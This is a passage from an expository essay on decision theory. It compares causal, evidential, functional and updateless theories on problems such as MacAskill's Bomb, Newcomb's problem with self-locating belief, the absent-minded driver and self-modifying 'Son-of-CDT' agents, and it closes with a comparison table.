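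Barnett thus disagrees with MacDermott and colleagues mainly about what counts as the policy. In the story of the two programs, MacDermott and colleagues identify a program's policy with its compiled code, which is separate for each player. Barnett identifies it with the original source code, which the players share. Barnett's rule would therefore have the agent set this common cause and cooperate.

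A drawback is that, under the rule, the machines in the two whiteboard stories should act differently because of what someone once wrote on a board, even if their code is identical. A functional agent would cooperate in both stories, since both machines run the same function.

The history may matter less in practice than this suggests, because an agent is rarely certain of it. With these payoffs, she should cooperate if her credence that she and her copy have a common origin of the first kind is above one in a thousand, the same threshold as for near copies. But if she knows that two designers arrived at the same code independently, the machines' resemblance, however close, gives her no causal reason to cooperate.

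### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT is a case he calls Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb that will slowly burn her to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to predict which box she would take. If he predicted Right, he put a bomb in Left. If he predicted Left, he left that box empty. His error rate was one in a trillion trillion. He left a note explaining that he predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and knows that she will never meet anyone again or face another predicted choice.

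Causal and evidential agents take Right and pay the $100. A functional agent takes Left, and so does an agent who follows updateless CDT, because her policy caused the simulation to choose as it did. If her policy is to take Left even when she sees the bomb, the predictor almost certainly foresaw this and didn't put a bomb there, so she pays nothing. If her policy is to take Right, she almost certainly pays $100. Taking Left therefore has the higher expected utility unless burning to death is worse for her than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

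MacAskill argues that any plausible decision theory must satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that when an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act will give her, she should choose the act that gives her the most. The agent in Bomb knows that taking Left will kill her and taking Right will cost her $100.

Bentham's Bulldog objects more bluntly that she sets herself on fire for no benefit. Being disposed to take Left may have been useful, but a useful disposition can still produce irrational acts. He adds a case where everyone is asleep and a predictor, right 99.9 per cent of the time, wakes only those it predicts will painfully cut off a leg thirty years later. Waking is very good for the agent, so she benefits from a policy of cutting off her leg. But when the time comes, she has already been awake for thirty years and gains nothing by doing it.

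Demski replies that a policy should be judged across all the branches of a problem, using the probabilities given in the problem. MacAskill's description implies that agents who would take Left almost never see a bomb. Demski compares the objection to that of a gambler who accepts a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and then calls the bet irrational. He also argues that a decision problem should specify how agents get into it, so that one can ask how each kind of agent would fare overall.

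The comparison with the gambler is imperfect because he has no choice left once he has lost, whereas the agent in Bomb can still pay $100 and live. Demski's reply requires her to treat herself as bound by a policy even though nobody has bound her to it, and MacAskill rejects this. But Guaranteed Payoffs also rules out leaving the visible $1,000 in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, and paying the driver after a safe journey home. Anyone who thinks either act is rational needs a reason other than Guaranteed Payoffs for taking Right. A causal theorist who evaluates policies but still updates can accept MacAskill's principle and take Right, but will do badly in both of those cases.

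Dai, commenting on MacAskill's post, points out that the story leaves open what the simulation saw. Suppose the simulation saw no bomb in Left. The agent can then adopt a policy of taking Left when it looks empty and Right when she sees a bomb. The simulation takes Left, so the predictor almost always puts no bomb there. If he makes his one mistake in a trillion trillion, she sees the bomb, pays $100 to take Right and survives. On this version, an updateless agent takes Right when she sees a bomb, just as a causal agent does.

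The conflict remains if the simulation also saw a bomb. Dai points out that the agent then cannot tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she cares only about herself, she may still prefer Right. A simulation ends whichever box it takes, so her choice affects her only if she is real, in which case she burns if she takes Left.

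## Causal agents unsure whether they are the copy

An ordinary causal agent can also have a reason to take one box in Newcomb's problem if she is unsure whether she is a simulation. She keeps the standard formula, and only her beliefs change. Suppose the predictor makes his forecast by simulating her in enough detail that the simulation goes through the same thoughts in front of the same boxes. She may be the original, facing boxes he has already filled, or the simulation, whose choice he will use to decide how to fill them. Philosophers call a belief about which of several similar observers one is a self-locating belief.

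The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested this way of defending one-boxing in 2005, and Neal did so in 2006. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work out what it implies. Let s be the agent's credence that she is the simulation, and suppose that she cares only about how much money the original gets. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill box B or leave it empty, so one-boxing gives the original $1,000,000 more than two-boxing, whatever the original goes on to do. If she is the original, the contents are fixed and one-boxing costs her $1,000. She should therefore take one box if:

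s × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000

This holds whenever s is above 1/1001. If she thinks the two possibilities equally likely, one-boxing is better by $499,500.

A functional agent gets a similar answer by supposing that her output changes both the forecast and her act, while the causal agent supposes that she changes only one of them and is unsure which.

### Whether she can tell

The argument fails if the simulation can tell that it is a simulation. A simulation that saw a sign reading "you are simulated" would take one box to enrich the original. The original, seeing no sign, would take both and leave with $1,001,000, and the forecast would be wrong. An accurate predictor therefore has to give the simulation the same evidence as the original.

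Bentham's Bulldog objects that he has evidence the simulation lacks. He knows he is conscious, and one can stipulate that the simulation is not. If an agent is certain of both, her credence that she is the simulation is zero, so under causal decision theory she should take both boxes.

However, the stipulation is hard to combine with an accurate simulation. If being conscious affects how the agent reasons, a simulation without consciousness may choose differently and so predict her choice poorly. If consciousness has no such effect, the simulation will also produce the sentence "I am conscious, so I am the original". An agent who says this therefore has some reason to question the basis for her confidence, although a conscious person may still insist that she knows directly that she is conscious.

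She also needs only a slight doubt about which she is. Suppose that, if faithful simulations were conscious, she would think herself equally likely to be the simulation or the original. She then needs a credence of only about 0.2 per cent that they are conscious.

One can also resist the argument by denying that the predictor simulates anyone. He may be reading genes or passports, in which case there is no simulation that an ordinary causal agent could be, and she takes both boxes. Cooper and colleagues consider a broader view, on which only an entity's behavior or function determines whether she might be that entity. She would then treat any process certain to match her choice as a possible version of herself, even if nobody built it as a simulation.

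### Whose money she wants

As in Bomb, an agent who cares only about whoever she turns out to be gains nothing if she is the simulation. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that being unsure who she is therefore gives her no reason to take only one box. She takes both boxes unless she is certain that she is the simulation.

A causal agent can't reply that taking one box would make the simulation take one box too, and so make her rich if she is the original. That reply relies on a link that her act does not cause.

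A causal agent who thinks she may be the simulation needs only a little concern for the original to prefer one-boxing. Suppose she has credence one half that she is the simulation and that, if she is, she values each dollar the original gets at some fraction of a dollar of her own. One-boxing is better if that fraction is above 0.001, or a tenth of a cent per dollar.

A faithful simulation has the original's desires but may not share this concern, because "I want to be rich" can express two different desires. It can mean that a particular person, with a certain name and history, should be rich, or that whoever is having this thought should be rich. In ordinary life the same events satisfy both desires, but once there is a simulation, an event can satisfy one without satisfying the other. Decision theorists usually take an agent's desires as given, so they have no standard grounds for telling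 her that she has the wrong one.

The utility function in updateless decision theory rules out the second desire. As Dai explained in the comments on MacAskill's post, the function assigns values to possible histories of the world, not to "centred" histories, which also specify which person in the history is "me". An agent with such a function can value the original's money and ignore the simulation's, or value both equally, but her preference must stay the same whatever she learns about where she is. The simulation and the original therefore always want the same outcome.

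Dai thinks this is a problem if the theory is meant for people, since people plausibly have selfish desires of the excluded kind. He thinks it is less of a problem for someone building an AI, who has no obvious reason to give it such desires. The causal version of one-boxing has the same restriction, but for a different reason. A causal agent can have selfish desires, but if she does, she takes both boxes.

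### How likely she is to be the simulation

Cooper and colleagues also describe a predictor who simulates the agent only if a fair coin lands tails. In that case, he fills box B if and only if the simulation takes one box. If the coin lands heads, he fills the box or leaves it empty at random, so he is right 75 per cent of the time overall.

When the agent faces the boxes, she might be the original after heads, the original after tails, or the simulation after tails. The case has the structure of the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a sleeper once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. Philosophers disagree about how confident the sleeper should be, on waking, that the coin landed heads.

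"Halfers" argue that she would face the choice at least once either way, so facing it gives her no evidence about the coin. On this view, she keeps a credence of one half in tails and splits it equally between the two tails positions, which makes her 25 per cent confident that she is the simulation. "Thirders" weight each position by how many times, on average, someone in her situation will occupy it. This makes the three positions equally likely, so she is 33 per cent confident that she is the simulation. The general form of this rule is called generalised thirding or the self-indication assumption (SIA).

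Both figures are far above 1/1001, but the difference matters when the predictor is weak. Suppose he simulates the agent with probability q and otherwise fills the box at random. The thirder's credence that she is the simulation is q/(1 + q), which exceeds 1/1001 once q exceeds 0.001. One-boxing becomes the better advance policy at the same point, where the predictor is right 50.05 per cent of the time. The halfer's credence is only q/2, so she keeps taking both boxes until the predictor is right about 50.1 per cent of the time. The thirder never does worse than the best advance policy, but the halfer does when the predictor's accuracy is between these two figures.

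### The absent-minded driver

Game theorists had already studied agents who face the same choice at several points and cannot tell those points apart. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. The second exit from the highway takes him home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed the other.

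If the driver has to settle on a single act, his best plan is to continue, which gets him the motel and a payoff of 1. But when he follows this plan and arrives at an intersection, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting seems worth half of 4, or 2. He now wants to abandon the plan, although his preferences have not changed and he knew all along that he would reach an intersection.

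He can do better by randomising. Let p be the probability with which he continues at each intersection. He reaches the second exit and takes it with probability p(1 − p), and passes both with probability p². The plan is therefore worth:

4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when p is 2/3, where it comes to 4/3.

Now put him at an intersection with this plan in mind. He always reaches the first intersection, and he reaches the second two times in three. If he weights them by how often he reaches them, his credence is 3/5 that he is at the first and 2/5 that he is at the second. As a causal agent, he considers changing what he does here while holding fixed what he does at the other intersection:

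Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

Continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

The two acts are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

The match arises because he prefers to continue when raising p would improve the plan, and to exit when lowering p would improve it. For any p, continuing is better than exiting by (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). The numerator is the rate at which the value of the whole plan rises with p, and the denominator is the number of intersections he expects to reach. He is therefore indifferent between continuing and exiting only at p = 2/3.

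The driver's beliefs matter here too. A halfer with the same plan would be 2/3 confident that he was at the first intersection. He would value exiting at 4/3 and continuing at 5/3, so he would always drive on. Piccione and Rubinstein also show how to exploit a causal halfer. In a problem where chance decides whether he faces a choice once or twice, a bookmaker offers him a bet each time. He wins $1.10 if he faces the choice only once, and loses $1 per bet if he faces it twice. He thinks the two cases are equally likely, so he accepts every bet and ends up either $1.10 ahead or $2 behind, an average loss of $0.45.

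Halfing may still be right for evidential agents. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues study evidential decision theory combined with a form of halfing, and causal decision theory combined with thirding. An evidential agent already treats her choice as evidence of what she does at every similar point, so if she also gave extra weight to branches with more such points, she would count those points twice.

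Piccione and Rubinstein consider another way to reason at the intersection. The driver could pick a new value of p for this intersection and any later one, while keeping his present belief about where he is. The only plan he would not then want to change is to exit with probability 5/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19, less than the 4/3 he could have had. They found both ways of reasoning appealing and did not firmly favor either.

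It seems that a causal agent should treat his choice at the other intersection as fixed. The driver forgets everything between intersections, so changing his mind at one cannot cause a change at the next. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) deny that there is any paradox. The driver has different things to consider when planning and when acting, but the decision that is optimal when he plans is also optimal when he acts, a point they repeat in *The Forgetful Passenger*.

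### The best advance policy is stable

The driver's case is an instance of a general theorem. Piccione and Rubinstein proved one version of it, and *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (Taylor 2016) proves a version that covers problems with predictors.

An agent passes through a series of states until it reaches a final one, which has a fixed utility. In each state it makes an observation and acts on that observation alone, because it remembers nothing earlier. The expected number of steps is finite. A policy π gives the probability of each act on each observation. Let f(s) be the number of times the agent can expect to be in state s if it follows π, and let Q(s, a) be the expected utility of doing a in s and following π from then on. On observing o, a causal agent with thirder beliefs prefers the acts that maximise:

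Σ f(s) × Q(s, a)

The sum is over the states in which the agent would observe o. A policy is stable if, for every observation, it gives positive probability only to the agent's preferred acts. The theorem is that every policy with the highest expected utility in advance is stable.

To prove this, suppose the agent's policy is already the best, but on observing o the agent would prefer act b to an act a that it sometimes takes. Moving a little probability from a to b would then raise the policy's value as assessed in advance, since the gain in each state counts once for every time the agent is in that state. This contradicts the assumption that the policy was already the best.

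Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) give the condition for stability. As Cooper and colleagues restate it, when everything that depends on the agent's policy is an exact copy of her, a policy is stable if and only if no small shift of probability towards any act would raise the policy's advance value.

To apply the theorem to a predictor, one treats the moment when the simulation chooses as a further state of the agent. Taylor lists both versions of Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging among the cases that fit, provided the predictor runs a copy of the agent. In the transparent version, the simulation must also see a full box, so the agent can't conclude from seeing the million that it is really there. She leaves the thousand because, if she is the simulation, doing so will cause the predictor to fill the real box.

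In counterfactual mugging, suppose the psychologist runs a simulation of the agent only if the coin lands heads, and tells the simulation that it landed tails. When he asks the agent for $5, she is equally likely to be the original after tails or the simulation after heads. If she cares about the original, the expected value of paying is $499,997.50, the same figure the updateless agent got by ignoring the coin. The causal agent gets this figure even after conditioning on being told "tails", because she would be told that in either position.

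The theorem assumes that all the copies want the same outcome, because only the final state has a utility. Game theorists often apply the same mathematics to teams. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives teams whose members can communicate only a little as one example of imperfect recall. Taylor leaves open what happens when the agent can simulate the predictor in turn.

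### A stable policy need not be the best

The converse of the theorem is false, because a policy can be stable without being the best. Suppose two copies each choose left or right without knowing which copy they are. Each gets 1 if both choose left, 2 if both choose right, and 0 if they differ. Choosing right is the best policy, and it is stable. But an agent who expects her copy to choose left expects to get 1 by choosing left and 0 by choosing right, so choosing left is stable too.

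The worst shared policy can be stable. If both copies choose right with probability 1/3, either act gives each copy an expected payoff of 2/3. Neither copy then has a reason to change, even though no shared policy has a lower expected payoff.

A causal agent can get stuck at "both left" because she considers changing only one choice at a time, and changing one alone makes things worse. A functional agent avoids this by supposing that the same function sets both choices, and an agent who compares whole policies avoids it by switching both copies to right at once. The causal agent could adopt the rule of following whichever stable policy is best, but then she would be choosing a policy in advance, and her beliefs about who she is would only ensure that she had no reason to depart from it.

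MacAskill's Bomb also has two stable answers if the simulation saw a bomb and the agent cares only about the original. Suppose she expects to take Right whenever she sees a bomb. The original will then almost always see one, so she is about equally likely to be the original or the simulation. Taking Left would save the original $100 if she is the simulation but burn her to death if she is the original, so she takes Right.

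Suppose instead that she expects to take Left. The original will then see a bomb only once in a trillion trillion times, while the simulation always sees one, so she is almost certain that she is the simulation. If she took Right, the predictor would put a real bomb in Left, the box the original is going to take, so she takes Left. Her choice therefore depends on which box she already expected to take.

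### Agents who know which twin they are

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with an exact copy, being unsure which player she is gives a selfish causal agent no reason to cooperate, because she expects to gain $1,000 by defecting whichever one she is. If she cared only about the first player's money, and thought herself equally likely to be either player, cooperating would be better by $499,500, as in Newcomb's problem. If she cared equally about both players' money, cooperating would be better by $999,000 whichever she was. But then the players' interests would not conflict, so the problem would be a Prisoner's Dilemma only in its dollar amounts.

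Carlsmith considers this case one of the strongest reasons to reject CDT. He finds it plainly wrong to defect against a deterministic twin who receives identical inputs and will do whatever one does. He also argues that the uncertainty is easy to remove. The agent could wear a blue hat and her twin a red one, and both could be told this. Or the copying process could change the twin's values, so that one of them wants a flourishing society and the other wants paperclips. Each would then know who she is. He thinks each should still cooperate if their choices remain closely correlated, but a causal agent could no longer justify cooperating by appealing to uncertainty about which one she is.

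A causalist can reply that the hats may weaken the correlation, since the twins no longer receive the same inputs. They may, but if we stipulate that hat colour doesn't affect how either twin decides, the causal agent still defects. The causalist can also accept that defecting is right, as Lewis did, but she can't use her ordinary beliefs about who she is to justify cooperating.

Cooper and colleagues accept the difficulty and illustrate it with twins in differently coloured shoes. Causal decision theory can miss the policy that would be best to adopt in advance whenever something that depends on the agent's policy is not among the things she thinks she might be. They propose letting her give credence to being such a thing even when its observations differ from hers. An agent who sees that her own shoes are blue would then reason as though she might be the twin in red ones.

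They then consider twins who are only similar. Dorothea and Theodora face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation is worth 3 to Dorothea, mutual defection 2, defecting against a cooperator 5, and cooperating with a defector 0. Theodora takes a drug that makes her forget, and chooses on two separate awakenings. She counts as defecting if she defects on either. Her probability of cooperating on each awakening rises nonlinearly with Dorothea's probability of cooperating, but never reaches 1.

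In one version, the curve has the shape it would have if Theodora simulated Dorothea three times on each awakening and, with probability 5/6, did what the majority of the simulations did. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so a thirder is 6/7 confident that she is simulated. Three policies are then stable: always defecting, cooperating with probability 0.36, and cooperating with probability 0.88. Cooperating with probability 0.88 is the best policy to choose in advance, worth about 2.19 to Dorothea. Cooperating with probability 0.36 is the worst of all possible policies, worth about 1.68.

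Some patterns of dependence could not be produced by any fixed number of simulations. For these, Cooper and colleagues weight each thing that depends on the agent by how quickly its behaviour changes as her policy changes. They prove that if the dependence is smooth, the best advance policy is always stable under the resulting beliefs. If the dependence can jump, no reasonable rule for assigning self-locating beliefs works in every case. A reasonable rule, roughly, gives some credence to being an exact copy who might exist and none to being in a situation that cannot arise.

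These credences differ greatly from the doubt that made the original argument persuasive. Theodora need not simulate anyone, and Dorothea may know this. Cooper and colleagues openly aim to find beliefs that would justify good policies. But an agent who can see her shoes and knows who she is seems to have no evidence for such beliefs, and the numbers look more like weights chosen to give the right answer than like credences.

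The remedy also removes the distinction between predictors and lesions. The formal setting specifies how other things vary with the agent's policy, but not why. It ranks policies by conditioning on them, as an evidential agent would. Cooper and colleagues note that one-boxing then comes out best even when the predictor only reads genes, although a causal agent planning at any time after her birth would take both boxes. She could one-box for causal reasons only if she gave some credence to being her own genes. Similarly, in the smoking lesion problem, she would have to reason as if she might be the lesion, and she would then give up smoking.

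## Causal agents that can rewrite themselves

A causal agent who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor has a causal reason to change herself first. If she becomes a one-boxer today and the predictor studies her tomorrow, the change causes him to fill box B. Ordinary CDT is enough to justify the change, even if she has no doubts about who she is. She applies it once, to choose the procedure that will make her later decisions. Critics call this successor to CDT "Son-of-CDT".

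### A scan before noon and a scan after

Suppose the agent can rewrite her own decision-making only at noon, and will face the two boxes at three o'clock. The predictor scans her once to predict her choice, and is right 99 per cent of the time.

If the scan is at one o'clock, he reads whatever she installed at noon. Her choice at noon then causes his forecast, so installing one-boxing is worth $990,000 to her and installing two-boxing only $11,000. She installs one-boxing, and would pay up to $979,000 for the chance to do so.

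If the scan was at eleven, the predictor has already made his forecast, including any guess about what the causal agent would do at noon. She treats that forecast as fixed. Whatever it was, she expects to get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, so she rewrites herself to make sure she will. The predictor could foresee this and has almost certainly left box B empty. A functional agent takes one box whichever scan was used, since both scans model the function whose output she sets. She expects $990,000 either way, so she doesn't need to rewrite herself.

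The causal agent can install a single rule for both cases: "take one box if he scanned me after noon, and both if he scanned me before." If she won't know the time of the scan, she weighs a gain of $979,000 from one-boxing if the scan comes after noon against a loss of $1,000 if it came before. She installs one-boxing if her credence in the later scan is above about 0.001. The successor therefore behaves differently from a functional agent only when it is nearly certain that the scan came first.

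Timing matters in the same way for copies. Suppose the agent can rewrite herself at noon, someone duplicates her at one o'clock, and the two play the Prisoner's Dilemma at three. The copy will inherit whatever she installs at noon, so she installs cooperation and each gets $1,000,000. If the duplication instead happens at eleven, the copy chooses separately what to install at noon. The agent holds her copy's choice fixed, finds that defecting pays $1,000 more, and installs defection. Her copy does the same, and each gets $1,000.

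Soares and Fallenstein give an agent two chances to change herself, one before she is copied and one after. She takes the first if she can, but if she misses it she declines the second, even though her copy would certainly change if she did. Her preferences are the same both times, but she treats more facts as beyond her influence as time passes. She can foresee this before the copying, so she acts then to stop her later self from treating those additional facts as fixed.

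### What the successor responds to

At noon the agent chooses the successor's policy π to maximise:

E[U | do(SUCCESSOR = π), observations up to noon]

A causal agent choosing how to rewrite itself applies CDT to policies, with the intervention placed at the rewrite. The intervention changes only the rewrite's causal effects, so the successor treats a forecast or a copy's choice as depending on its policy only if the rewrite can influence it.

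The timing of the forecast is only a rough guide to whether the rewrite affects it. Suppose the predictor makes his forecast at one o'clock from a record of her code saved at eleven. The forecast comes after the rewrite but is not an effect of it, so she takes both boxes. *Son of CDT*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives the same verdicts. The successor takes one box if the predictor examined the successor, and both if he examined the original agent and worked out what she would build. Any agents that the successor builds keep the original reference point.

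Identical causal agents can defect against each other. Suppose someone copies a causal agent at eleven, both agents rewrite themselves at noon, and someone copies each again at one. All four now run the same code. If they know their own histories, each cooperates with the one that shares its noon rewrite and defects against the other two. A functional agent would cooperate with all three.

The formula also has a cut-off for information. The successor ignores what it learns after noon when ignoring it would have been the better policy, but it still uses what the agent already knew. Suppose the agent faces counterfactual mugging and the psychologist will study her at one. If she does not yet know how the coin landed, she installs a policy of paying the $5, which is worth $499,997.50 to her. If she already knows that it landed tails, paying can only cost her $5, so she installs a policy of refusing.

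In a 2026 comment on Elias Schmied's newsletter, Yudkowsky wrote that a causal agent who commits herself in this way becomes Son-of-CDT instead of a functional agent, and that Son-of-CDT "loses all precommitment races". The dated example supports the first claim, since the agent could have installed FDT at noon but chose not to because FDT would have given up $1,000 in the case of the eleven o'clock scan.

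The second half concerns contests in which each side tries to commit to a hard line first. Suppose two agents must agree on how to divide $10 or get nothing. If the opponent read the original agent's code before she rewrote herself, saw that she and any successor she built would give way, and resolved to accept no less than $9, the successor takes the remaining dollar. But if he sets his demand after the rewrite, by reading the successor's code, she can build the successor to refuse less than half, and he will see that it does. "All" is therefore too strong, because the successor loses only to opponents whose demands derive from the original agent and who know that the successor came from her.

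The hybrid depends on two assumptions. The first is that predictors respond to what the successor does, not to how it decides. If someone were going to pay a fortune to agents who choose alphabetically, a causal agent would install alphabetical choice. The second is that she is sure she is the original. If the predictor used his eleven o'clock scan to simulate her whole day, she may be in the simulation when she reaches noon. If she also cares about the original's money, a credence of one in a thousand that she is in the simulation is enough to make her install one-boxing for the early scan too. Yudkowsky's claim is most likely to hold for predictors who reason about her code without running it.

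### Blackmail based on the original code

The successor does badly in problems that began before the rewrite. Soares and Fallenstein argue that these problems need not become rarer, because anyone who keeps the agent's original code can create new ones at any time.

In their example, an honest researcher has the original code of a wealthy trading program. He can release a virus that will cost him and the program $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million. He is cautious and releases the virus only if he is confident that the program will pay. After he obtains the code but before he decides whether to release the virus, the program can rewrite itself so that it would refuse to pay.

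If the program were the sort that takes this chance to commit to refusing, the researcher would see that in its original code and leave it alone. A causal program doesn't take the chance because the researcher is studying the old code, so by its calculation the rewrite can't affect what he does. If he releases the virus, refusing will cost $150 million and paying will cost $100 million. Committing to refuse therefore seems to lose the program an extra $50 million, and it might pay up to $49 million to avoid such a commitment. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus.

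The program would not benefit from rewriting itself earlier, because its original code was fixed before it first ran. The case depends on the program being certain that it is not the researcher's model. It also depends on the predictor having detailed access to the original, which is easy to imagine for software but much harder for a person.

### Useful dispositions and rational acts

CDT recommends becoming a one-boxer at noon, but at three, once the forecast has been made, it still ranks two-boxing $1,000 higher. A causal theorist can therefore say that the agent was rational to install a disposition to act irrationally.

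Parfit's 1984 case of the robber, which Barnett discusses, is meant to show that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. A man breaks into a house and orders the owner to open a safe full of gold, or he will shoot the owner's children one by one. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. Refusing is dangerous, but so is handing over the gold, because the robber may kill the family to stop them reporting his licence plate number. The owner takes a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and soon tells the robber that he loves his children, so please kill them. Threats and torture no longer work on him, and the robber can only flee. Taking the drug was plainly rational, but Parfit holds that what the owner does under its influence is still irrational.

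Barnett doubts the second claim. The owner's behaviour under the drug is part of the plan with the best expected result, so a theory that evaluates policies would endorse it. A causal agent needs the drug because, in her right mind, she would write down the number of the car after the robber left, and the robber, knowing this, would have reason to kill her first. An agent who follows the best policy would not report him even if she were sober. She would still take the drug, because the robber can't read her policy as Newcomb's predictor can and needs a visible sign.

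This works well for the car number, which a sober agent could deliberately leave unrecorded, but less well for the raving. Parfit's owner runs some risk of hurting his children while drugged, which would be a side effect of the plan and not part of the reason it was good. Barnett counts everything done under the drug as rational, and so seems not to distinguish the acts a policy prescribes from the accidents it risks.

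Gauthier argued that if it is rational for people to become disposed to keep mutually beneficial agreements, it is rational for them to keep those agreements, even when breaking one would be better for them. Parfit's (2001) *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* renewed an old objection to this inference. Someone may benefit from becoming a person who ignores threats, because nobody gains by threatening such a person. But if someone makes a sincere threat anyway, ignoring it may be disastrous, and the disposition's earlier usefulness gives the threatened person no reason to ignore it.

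Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines the two main answers that defenders of resolute choice give. One is that it can be rational not to reopen a settled question. The other is that agents should assess ways of deliberating instead of single acts, and then follow the best one even against their present preferences. Parfit's threatened man can respond to either answer by asking why he should not reconsider now.

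*You're Not One "You"*, a post on LessWrong, argues that settling the matter by seeing who ends up better off is circular. It starts from a counterfactual mugging in which a player receives $2 on heads if they would pay $1 on tails, and then splits the player into three people. Alice accepts the bet, Bob collects on heads, and Clare is asked to pay on tails. Alice cares about Bob and Clare equally, so she wants Clare to pay. Clare cares only about herself, so she refuses, and nobody would call her irrational. If a single player's earlier and later selves are related in the same way, then a policy of paying does better by the earlier self's measure and worse by the later self's, and neither result shows whose measure to use.

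The argument suits the coin toss better than the dated scan. In the scan case, the agent wants money for the same person in the same bank account at noon and at three o'clock. Her two selves differ only about what to hold fixed, so treating them as people with different interests does not explain their disagreement.

### Commitment theory

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (July 2026), Schmied proposed that FDT and its relatives address a separate question from the older theories, and left the word "rational" to the older ones. Schmied asks the reader to make one very general resolution, the "great commitment", to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed to in advance. Commitment theory is the study of what this resolution covers.

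The post motivates the commitment with a predictor who threatens to publish an embarrassing secret unless he gets $100, and who would not have made the threat if he had expected a refusal. Everyone agrees that being committed to refusing would be good. The post later applies the commitment to a version of MacAskill's Bomb in which the right box holds glitter that will take hours to clean up. The agent sees a live bomb in the left box and calculates that her past self would have accepted a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to avoid the cleaning. She weeps and takes the left box. She thinks the act makes no sense by ordinary standards, but does it out of loyalty to her past self.

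Yudkowsky's remark about Son-of-CDT was a reply to this proposal. If a causal agent makes the great commitment for causal reasons, the commitment covers only what making it can affect. Schmied answered that this hardly matters for people, because nobody has predicted people's earlier selves in enough detail to distinguish someone who would later make the commitment from someone who would adopt FDT. That is a fair answer for people, but it does not help a program whose original code is on file, the case Soares and Fallenstein had in mind.

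Another commenter independently arrived at the information cut-off, noting that the commitment would make people ignore only what they learn after making it. Others doubted that they could keep it. One would pay a few hundred dollars for the sake of a past self but would not burn to death. If the commitment binds as Parfit's drug does, the agent at the boxes has no choice left to assess. If it does not, she needs a reason to honour it, and under CDT she has none at that point. Schmied's answer is loyalty, but that is a new value or norm and does not follow from the causal calculation that recommended the commitment.

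The philosopher Kenny Easwaran took the division further than Schmied wanted. Easwaran thinks CDT is right about which act is rational and FDT about which decision algorithm is, and that Newcomb's problem shows that the rational algorithm does not always produce the rational act. Easwaran compares this to the dispute over whether to judge acts or rules by their consequences. Schmied replied that defenders of FDT also claim that the act itself is correct, and Schmied agrees with them. Yudkowsky objected that FDT holds the algorithm fixed and compares its possible outputs, rather than comparing algorithms.

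Dai, whose updateless theory is one of those being renamed, did not want to give up the word. He thought it was premature to concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational before ruling out the simpler view that they should just do what is rational at all times. Schmied offered commitment theory mainly as an easier way to start a conversation, and says in a footnote that it ultimately fails. The later sequence *Decision theory and metaphysics* argues that the full view needs metaphysical commitments, and defends them.

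## Where the modified theories agree and where they differ

Most of these changes to CDT make an agent take one box in Newcomb's problem, so it does little to distinguish the resulting theories. MacDermott and colleagues compare six theories on Newcomb's problem, its transparent version and the Prisoner's Dilemma with an exact copy, and find only four different sets of answers. EDT matches an updateful form of FDT on all three problems, and updateless EDT matches FDT itself. Four more problems separate both pairs: Newcomb's problem with a predictor who reads a gene, the smoking lesion, counterfactual mugging, and XOR blackmail (the termite letter).

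An asterisk marks a verdict that depends on a further assumption.

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent, box seen full | Gene-based | Exact copy | Smoking lesion | Mugging, after tails | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One* | Both | One* | Cooperate* | Refrain* | Refuse | Pay |
| CDT | Both | Both | Both | Defect | Smoke | Refuse | Refuse |
| Updateless EDT | One | One | One* | Cooperate | Refrain* | Pay | Refuse |
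| Updateless CDT | One | One | Both | Defect* | Smoke | Pay | Refuse |
| Updateful FDT (close to TDT) | One | Both | Both | Cooperate | Smoke | Refuse | Refuse* |
| FDT | One | One | Both | Cooperate | Smoke | Pay | Refuse |
| CDT with self-locating belief | One* | One* | Both | Defect* | Smoke | Pay* | Refuse* |
| Successor of CDT | One* | One* | Both | Cooperate* | Smoke | Pay* | Refuse |
| Pragmatic FDT | One | One* | Both | Cooperate | Smoke | Pay* | Refuse* |

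The gene-based version and the smoking lesion divide the theories in the same way. Every theory that intervenes on something holds the gene fixed and recommends taking both boxes. The two evidential theories recommend taking one, because a one-boxing choice or policy is evidence that the agent lacks the two-boxing gene. This evidential argument assumes she doesn't already know the inclinations through which the gene works.

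In counterfactual mugging, an agent's choice depends mainly on whether she updates on the coin toss. EDT, CDT and updateful FDT treat tails as settled and keep the $5. The self-locating agent also updates, but she pays if the psychologist might be simulating her after heads and she cares about the original's money. The same two conditions make her take one box in the first two columns. Against a copy, she defects if she cares only about herself.

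The asterisks for the successor mark the assumptions that the prediction or the copying came after the rewrite, and that she rewrote herself before she saw the box or learned how the coin landed. The asterisks for pragmatic FDT mark the assumption that the agent compares policies from the standpoint she had before her observations, which the theory's four steps don't specify. The asterisk for updateless CDT marks the assumption that the agent's policy and her copy's are separate physical things.

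### XOR blackmail

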